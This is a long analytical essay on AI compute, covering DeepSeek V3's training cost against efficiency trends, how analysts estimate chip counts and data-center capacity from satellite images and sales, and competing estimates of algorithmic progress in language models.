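The training dates make the expected saving somewhat less than eightfold. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, and he put the age difference at seven to ten months. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2 to 4^(10/12) ≈ 3.2 over that period. Doubling this because V3 was the weaker model gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. At the rate his team published in 2020, the expected saving would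 be only about threefold.

The actual saving depends on what "a few" means:

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | How many times cheaper V3 was |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 |
| $30 million | 5.4 |
| $40 million | 7.2 |
| $50 million | 9.0 |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was right on Amodei's trend. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was slightly expensive for its date, and if it cost $50 million, the top of the expected range was about one and a half times V3's cost. In every case V3 was within about a factor of two of the prediction. This seems enough to reject the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was behind the trend, because Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's exact cost.

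Whether V3 beat the trend depends largely on whether it really was a factor of two behind Sonnet. If it was as good as Sonnet, the expected saving drops to between 2.2 and 3.2 times, and V3 beats the trend on every row of the table. On DeepSeek's own tests the two models were about equal. Amodei says Sonnet was notably ahead in many internal and external tests, especially in real-world coding, and he thought a factor of two was generous to V3. This is hard to settle with benchmarks because doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3% on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted.

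Amodei had reasons to prefer his conclusion. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier. By his own account, he wrote the essay to defend those controls against the charge that DeepSeek had made them pointless. He also already knew V3's cost when he chose the comparison model and the size of V3's handicap. But he praised V3's engineering as genuinely innovative and said Anthropic had noticed it in December.

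CSIS, which also supported export controls, reached the same conclusion about cost, and also did so afterwards. It compared the trend to Moore's law, under which chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years since the 1960s. Moore's law let people predict how good chips would be, but not that Intel would lose its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown described the access effect in 2023, before any of these models existed. It likewise implied that more organizations would catch up, but not which ones or when.

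A trend for the whole field also can't be used to predict how a particular company will do. In a July 2024 interview, later translated by ChinaTalk, Liang estimated that China's best developers needed four times the compute of the world leaders: twice as much because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice again because they used data less efficiently. Someone who accepted both Liang's estimate and Amodei's trend would have expected a model like V3 to cost DeepSeek about $22 million. Liang's numbers were rough, and he may have been modest. But if he was even half right, DeepSeek closed a large gap within months, which it would not have done by merely keeping up with the trend.

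The calculation also covers only V3, while the market reacted to R1. Amodei explained R1 differently. He argued that reasoning training was new, that everyone was still spending little on it, and that an extra million dollars could bring huge gains. For a short time, any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore catch up with o1 cheaply. This fits what DeepSeek later disclosed, since R1's training added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours. But R1 didn't continue the fourfold trend, and an observer who knew only that trend would not have predicted it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* complained that the essay didn't mention R1-Zero, although it was arguably DeepSeek's most important result.

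### Why so many people missed it

Some of the surprise came from commentators who misread the cost figure, comparing the price of V3's final training run with the whole budgets of American companies. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim misleading because it left out research and experiments. DeepSeek had disclosed that omission in its report. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

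This explains why people thought the cost gap was so large, but not the timing, because they could have made the same mistake in December.

Smaller claims had also caused no panic. The founder of 01.AI, another Chinese company, seems to have said that its Yi-Lightning model, released in October 2024, cost about $3 million to train. The unverified claim came up in a discussion of DeepSeek's efficiency in *AI #99*, a newsletter from the last days of the Biden administration.

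Belief in a long American lead probably mattered more. In December 2024, Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the few benchmarks that Google reported, according to Patel and colleagues. Markets hardly reacted. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that rivals to o1 were bound to appear quickly, and that the shock was seeing a little-known Chinese startup get there first. DeepSeek wasn't strictly first, given Google's model, but people reacted much more strongly to similar progress when it came from China. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek, unlike Google, also released its model's parameters and a startlingly low cost figure.

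Liang had seen the same reaction on a smaller scale. When the interviewer asked in July 2024 why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, he said that innovations like it were quite ordinary by American standards, and that it surprised people because it came from a Chinese company.

Americans didn't need to read Chinese to learn about DeepSeek. The V2 paper was in English, anyone could download the model, and English-language newsletters had explained why it mattered. The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, with details down to the size of its offices. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang from that May, described his plan to move from finance into large AI models. High-Flyer is the hedge fund he co-founded, and it owns DeepSeek. But the Chinese ranking that omitted DeepSeek would have misled a diligent analyst. Although language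 may have delayed some people, those who ignored Clark and SemiAnalysis in May 2024 would probably have ignored a translated interview as well.

Officials had more reason to misjudge the export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. CSIS's government sources said that officials expected Chinese companies to be left with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and thought that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. Instead, Nvidia slowed the links on its existing chips and left their processing power alone. For the A100, it did this by blowing tiny built-in fuses that it normally used to work around manufacturing defects. The H800 needed a minor redesign.

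Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022. It did not ban the modified chips until October 2023. During the year in between, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of those sales were of chips that had little to do with AI. DeepSeek stated in its V2 paper that it used H800s, so by May 2024 anyone could see that a capable Chinese developer had obtained chips from this period.

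Some critics say the controls produced the surprise. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that DeepSeek's engineers worked on efficiency because they couldn't buy unlimited computing power. Amodei denies that this was the main cause. Brundage thinks the controls probably made DeepSeek find some techniques sooner, but that it would still have done better with more chips. V3's design fits his view. Its engineers restricted each token to four machines to cope with the slow connections, but they also used mixture of experts, which saves compute on any chip. Liang said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

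Both sides tend to overlook how few chips V3 needed. High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s before there were any controls, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes them as the first cluster of that size in Asia. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would deliver 1.25×10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to complete V3's 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. High-Flyer also used its chips for trading, and A100s can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that V3's engineers relied on, so training V3 on them would have taken longer. Still, an analyst who knew only about the chips High-Flyer openly admitted owning could have worked out, before V3 existed, that DeepSeek had enough hardware to train it.

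## How well can outsiders count chips and see what they are used for?

Outsiders could work out what High-Flyer's A100s were capable of because the fund had told an interviewer how many it owned. Most developers don't disclose such figures, so analysts count chips either by starting with the makers' sales and working out who bought the chips, or by starting with the data centers and working out what is inside them.

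Counting chips from sales is simple in principle. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, and an analyst can divide the revenue from AI chips by an estimated average price. Customers' spending reports and earnings calls help analysts estimate how many chips each owner has. The total is fairly reliable because only a few companies design nearly all the world's AI chips. The estimates for each owner are less reliable, especially in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's data center capacity, for all kinds of computing, differ by a factor of 15.

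### Estimating power from the roof

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It looks for buildings that have cooling units on the roof or alongside, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units matter most because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat a building can remove indicates how much power its chips can draw.

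Epoch's analysts fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. If they know the type of chip, or can guess it from what the owner has been buying, they convert power into chips:

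number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead).

The second overhead is about 1.74 for a typical AI server, which means that for every watt the chips draw, the rest of the server and the network draw another 0.74 watts.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in the building's permit works out to about 212 megawatts. Few cases allow such a direct check. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two either way, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. But the analysts had tuned the model on those same cases, so it may do worse on new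 ones.

Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's model first gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. An air quality permit usually lists the number and size of the backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the building's peak demand. Epoch's six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. But paperwork can lag behind construction. Civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, believing there were 33. The state regulator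 then put the number at 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

Interpretations of the images are hard to check. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, and SemiAnalysis sells its model and doesn't publish it.

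No one has found all the data centers either. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they could account for a lot of capacity.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has built a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity for Epoch AI mostly from satellite images:

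1. **Choosing the buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.
2. **Estimating the power.** The cooling model gave 286 megawatts for the four buildings. Epoch then multiplied by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which brings the figure down to about 216 megawatts.
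3. **Checking what is running.** In some images the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Vapor hung over one of the buildings. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating, with about 170 megawatts between them.
4. **Identifying the chips.** No satellite can see through the roof, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
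5. **Converting to a common unit.** A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100. The whole site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The top of the 90% range, 141,000, is almost four times the bottom, 36,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's estimated sales. Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs available by August 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

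They compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the site in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI began in 2025 and SpaceX now owns. SemiAnalysis had tracked its early growth in the same way. In August 2025 it counted 119 chillers there, inferred about 200 megawatts of cooling, and concluded that this was enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A year later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave the figures in the right-hand column:

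| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power in operation | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Likely chips | Ascend 910C, some 910B | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Watts per H100-equivalent | about 2,100 | about 850 |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times Horinger's power but about 14 times its computing capacity, because Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt. An analyst who compared only the cooling equipment would overestimate Horinger's relative capacity by a factor of 2.5. Similarly, Amazon's New Carlisle campus has slightly more power than Colossus 2, but Cottier and Bye name Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

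Still, Horinger is far behind Colossus 2 on any reasonable reading, with an estimated 3% to 13% of its capacity.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling barely affects the worldwide chip count, since Nvidia has already counted the sale, but it makes the counts for individual countries wrong, because the chip appears to belong to the buyer who passed it on. Renting has a similar effect. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and an analyst looking at the building will count them as Malaysia's.

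Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access alone at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Epoch's estimate for Horinger.

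Estimates of rented compute have wide margins because rental contracts are usually private. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses all the capacity that cloud companies could rent out as its upper limit and publicly known deals as its lower limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this capacity unless it makes cloud companies check who their customers are.

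Physical evidence of smuggling tends to come in small pieces. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up in a Chinese data center, and traced one server rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). A rack of that type holds 72 chips. The same month, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found fingerprints of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, in Chinese models. The fingerprints are evidence that the developers had access to such chips, but they don't show how many the developers used or whether they smuggled or rented them.

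In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that people can hide a billion dollars of economic activity but would find it hard to hide ten billion. Epoch's cost model assumes $26 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt, so $1 billion would equip a site of about 38 megawatts and $10 billion one of about 385. A 38-megawatt site is well below the size at which Epoch's analysts start to have trouble. A 385-megawatt site would have more than twice the power now running at Horinger, and someone would almost certainly notice it. But an owner could split $10 billion of chips among ten small buildings, and satellite images would then help much less.

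Large purchases can be traced through financial records even when the buildings are small. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Bloomberg had reported that total by December 2025, but US authorities suspected that some of the chips had gone to China and were still investigating in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion.

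Amodei's claim seems about right on whether the chips exist, but too optimistic about who has them. The billion dollars he concedes is also a lot of hardware. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 38 megawatts can run about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the cluster that trained V3.

### DeepSeek's chips

Estimates of DeepSeek's own fleet show how hard it is to count the chips of a single company. SemiAnalysis's figure of about 50,000 Hopper chips spread widely, often as if all of them were H100s. In January 2025 the firm had described a mixture of about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US banned the H800, and it calculates at only about 15% of an H100's speed, although its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. In H100-equivalents, the fleet comes to

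10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500,

or about half the headline number.

If the leaked minutes of a July 2026 meeting with investors are genuine, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different figure. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H-series" chips, most delivered in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes.

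| Source | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Waves, May 2023 | 10,000 A100s owned by High-Flyer | 3,200 |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s used to train V3 | 2,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | 50,000 Hopper chips of three types | 24,500 |
| Leaked minutes, July 2026 | 20,000 "H-series" equivalents | 20,000, if the unit is the H100 |

The gap between the last two rows is larger than it looks. If most of the 20,000 chips had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 that spring, less than half of what SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier. SemiAnalysis may have been wrong, or it may have included chips that DeepSeek rented or shared with High-Flyer. Liang also had reasons to give a low number, because he was raising money and telling investors that a lack of computing power was holding the company back. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*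 reports that the minutes also record him saying DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", which a company might prefer to leave out of its total.

According to the minutes, Huawei had allocated another 16,000 chips to DeepSeek, and Liang considered these equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models. For training the largest models, he estimated that one of Nvidia's latest chips is worth eight to ten of Huawei's, because the chips must constantly exchange data and Huawei's clusters lose more time to delays and failures. The H100-equivalent is based only on peak speed, so it does not reflect this difference.

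### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of the chips in a building wouldn't show who uses them or for what. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. According to Cleanview, SpaceX disclosed its contracts with Anthropic in its filing to go public. Satellite images couldn't have revealed those contracts, and many similar arrangements remain secret.

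Images also cannot show whether the chips are serving customers, running experiments or training one large model. Power use gives few clues, since data centers typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity whatever the work. Training a model to reason is especially hard to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends most of its time writing attempts at problems, which makes much the same demands on the hardware as answering users.

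Analysts use financial figures to estimate how a company divides its computing between uses. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply that about 60% of its 2025 computing budget went to developing models. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. A minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

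Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model. If Anthropic had spent a fifth of its $4.1 billion for training and research on final runs, they would have taken about $0.8 billion, or 12% of its whole computing budget. An outsider who knew the budget exactly but assumed all of it went into final runs would then overestimate the spending on them about eightfold. This error is much larger than those Epoch's analysts usually make when they estimate a building's power.

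Outsiders were unsure how DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage. Cunningham calculated that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the training that follows pretraining, but he found nothing to establish that DeepSeek had pretrained V4 on them.

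Outsiders can learn more from a developer's account of a model than from pictures of the developer's buildings. The Chinese delivery company Meituan said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, each with less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham used this to rule out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, which has at least 112. Huawei's 910B, which has 64, fits the description. He estimated from the model's active parameters and training data that training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly a month's work for such a cluster. Meituan didn't say how long the run took, so its description is consistent but unconfirmed.

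### Upper limits and rankings

A count of chips does allow an outsider to calculate the most that a site could do. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus can perform 1.6×10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. The 910C would probably have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed, and Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' theoretical speed in a large, well-tuned training run. In a hundred days, or 8.64×10⁶ seconds, the site could therefore complete

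0.8×10²⁰ × 0.3 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

Cottier and Bye's range for the number of chips gives a result between about 0.9×10²⁶ and 3.6×10²⁶. Even the upper figure is below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so an official could be fairly confident that nobody had trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute at Horinger that year. But the site could have done V3's pretraining in less than two days, and those days would have looked like any others to someone watching the cooling towers.

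Outsiders can also use counts to rank companies or sites when the gaps between them are large. Epoch AI estimated that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. When sites are close in size, their order is mostly guesswork. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the estimate for Horinger itself spans a fourfold range, so they can't say which is largest.

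Both the limits and the rankings apply to physical compute. If Huawei's customers used methods three times as efficient as an analyst assumed, they could get up to 6×10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute from Horinger in those hundred days.

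## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews published estimates of how much more efficiently developers use compute each year. The headline figures range from about 3× to 60×, and their error ranges extend from 1.1× to 300×.

Estimates differ partly because researchers use one name, algorithmic progress, for two things. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches a new level of ability. Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to reach that same level falls over the following years. Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency that helps the best models reach levels no model has reached before. An official needs the rate of catch-up progress to predict who else will soon have an ability, and the rate of frontier progress to predict what the leading company will build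 next.

Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, because researchers can wait for a model that matches an earlier one with less compute and compare the two. To measure frontier progress, they would have to know how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used at the time.

### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, training data and loss on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token is worth more every year:

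L = a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β,

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The fit supplies the other values. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h even if physical compute stays the same. Their preferred version put g + h at about 0.99, which means that the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. That is 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8× and 6.3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, 2× to 6×, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

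The fit treats all developers in a given year as equally good, which they aren't. Researcher Parker Whitfill points out that this could bias the result either way. If the most skilled developers use the most compute, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute and underestimates progress. If skilled teams tend to use less compute, the fit overestimates progress. Anson Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be nine times slower, or 1.1× a year.

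Ho and colleagues used a different method in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks. They looked at families of models that one company had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Within a family, any difference in ability should come from compute, so they could write

ability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is what extra compute is worth and b is the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would need e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times the compute to gain as much, so the estimate is 6× a year. But only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×.

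Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls. He used ability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one index, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several scores, he fitted a trend line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line. An average weighted by his judgment of which lines were most reliable gave 57× a year, which he rounded to 60×.

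The individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with, by Epoch's estimate, roughly a tenth of the compute. Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability, so the models that followed it looked like rapid progress, even though nobody had made training ten times more efficient in a week.

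Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper that found 6×, objected in the comments that a few such models accounted for Scher's whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the figures were too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also get part of their score from using more compute when they answer. But he agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

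Scher and Shah then forecast how much compute it would take in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier that took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected the compute needed to fall 20-fold and Shah expected it to fall 13-fold, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested.

Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth as much training compute as Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, and did better. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 40 a year. However, the newer model cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens for each answer.

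### Gains that grow with scale

The rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small models with and without each improvement, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

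Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The baseline was an LSTM, the leading type of language model before developers switched to the Transformer in about 2017. At this small scale, a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so compute multipliers measured one at a time can't safely be multiplied together.

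The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The researchers measured a 7.9-fold advantage at a fairly high loss and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2023, they calculated that even an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year.

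This means a yearly efficiency gain can come from larger training runs alone, and its size depends on the model used for comparison. If a developer had adopted the Transformer in 2017, then stopped improving its methods but kept buying chips, its models would still seem to become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM as training runs get larger, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

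The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also did not test training data, and they covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning training.

Steven Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, the core training methods have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the 2024 estimate mostly measured the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scale. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and to engineering, whose gains are limited because chips can't be more than 100% busy.

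Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's guess of 4× a year counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed. It then buys more chips, and delays in the larger network cut the figure to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a compute multiplier of 1.5. An outsider who has already counted the new chips should record no gain, because the chips are used as efficiently as they were before the expansion.

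As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 works out to 1.9× a year, and he guesses that better data contributed the most. This fits his argument, but GPT-2 was a small model even for its time, and the gains may have been larger for big models.

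Some readers replied that Amodei had meant the current rate, not an average since 2018. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but after other comments he raised his own estimate of the gains in core methods from 3–5× to 10×. He stresses that he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model.

Anson Ho, whose estimate he had criticized, agreed that month that most published figures were misleading because they mixed new inventions with better data and larger scale. But Ho doubts that scale explains everything, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He still guesses that the compute needed for a given ability, counting all stages of training, falls about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

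### Evidence from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price customers paid to reach a given score on tests of science and mathematics fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of this fall came from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove that effect, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which competing companies can host. They also divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year.

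This figure measures the cost of running a model rather than training it, so its similarity to the 3× from 2024 doesn't confirm that estimate. The two costs can move in opposite directions. For example, a company can train a small model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which uses more training compute but makes each answer cheaper. The rate also depended heavily on ability. Before those adjustments, the price fell 31× a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

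*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price study because his model concerns the cost of running AI systems that do research. He gave a sixth each to the 2024 estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gains that don't depend on scale, which is only 9% a year. The paper dates from October 2026, but all four inputs are from 2025 or earlier, so the combined rate is weak evidence about the newest models.

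| Source | Compute counted | Measure of ability | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | Loss | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | Many benchmarks | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Origin* | Pretraining, compared with an LSTM | Loss | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price* | Running the model | Benchmarks | about 3× |
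| Scher | Mostly pretraining, with distilled models | Ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× |

Studies that use benchmarks tend to find faster progress than those that use loss. Training a model on educational text instead of random web pages may greatly improve its score on a science exam while hardly improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles. Reasoning training also raises benchmark scores, and Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some tests. The 2024 estimate excludes this gain because it covers only pretraining. Scher's figures include the gain but mostly leave out the compute used for reasoning training, although he thinks this was less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models he studied.

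### Leading models and small models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the frontier and catch-up in the same data. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, which were about 20 months apart, or around 3.5× a year.

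Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. The starting point exaggerates this growth, because the best early model in the comparison was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen only about 25-fold in two years. Still, the result is evidence that clever methods are not the main reason the best models perform well.

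Efficiency mattered much more at lower scores. The compute needed to score 15%, adjusted for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first reached that score, these are rates of about 6× and 60× a year. Including more developers can therefore raise a moderate estimate to one as high as Scher's.

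Efficiency also varied a lot within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. An outsider who knows a company's average efficiency could still badly misjudge the efficiency of its next model. Microsoft had the highest average, about 60 times that of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft's models in this period included the small Phi models, whose training relied heavily on text generated by other models.

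### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). A developer that has the teacher's parameters can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than the single next token in ordinary text. A developer with only paid access to the teacher usually sees just its answers, but can train the student on them like any other text.

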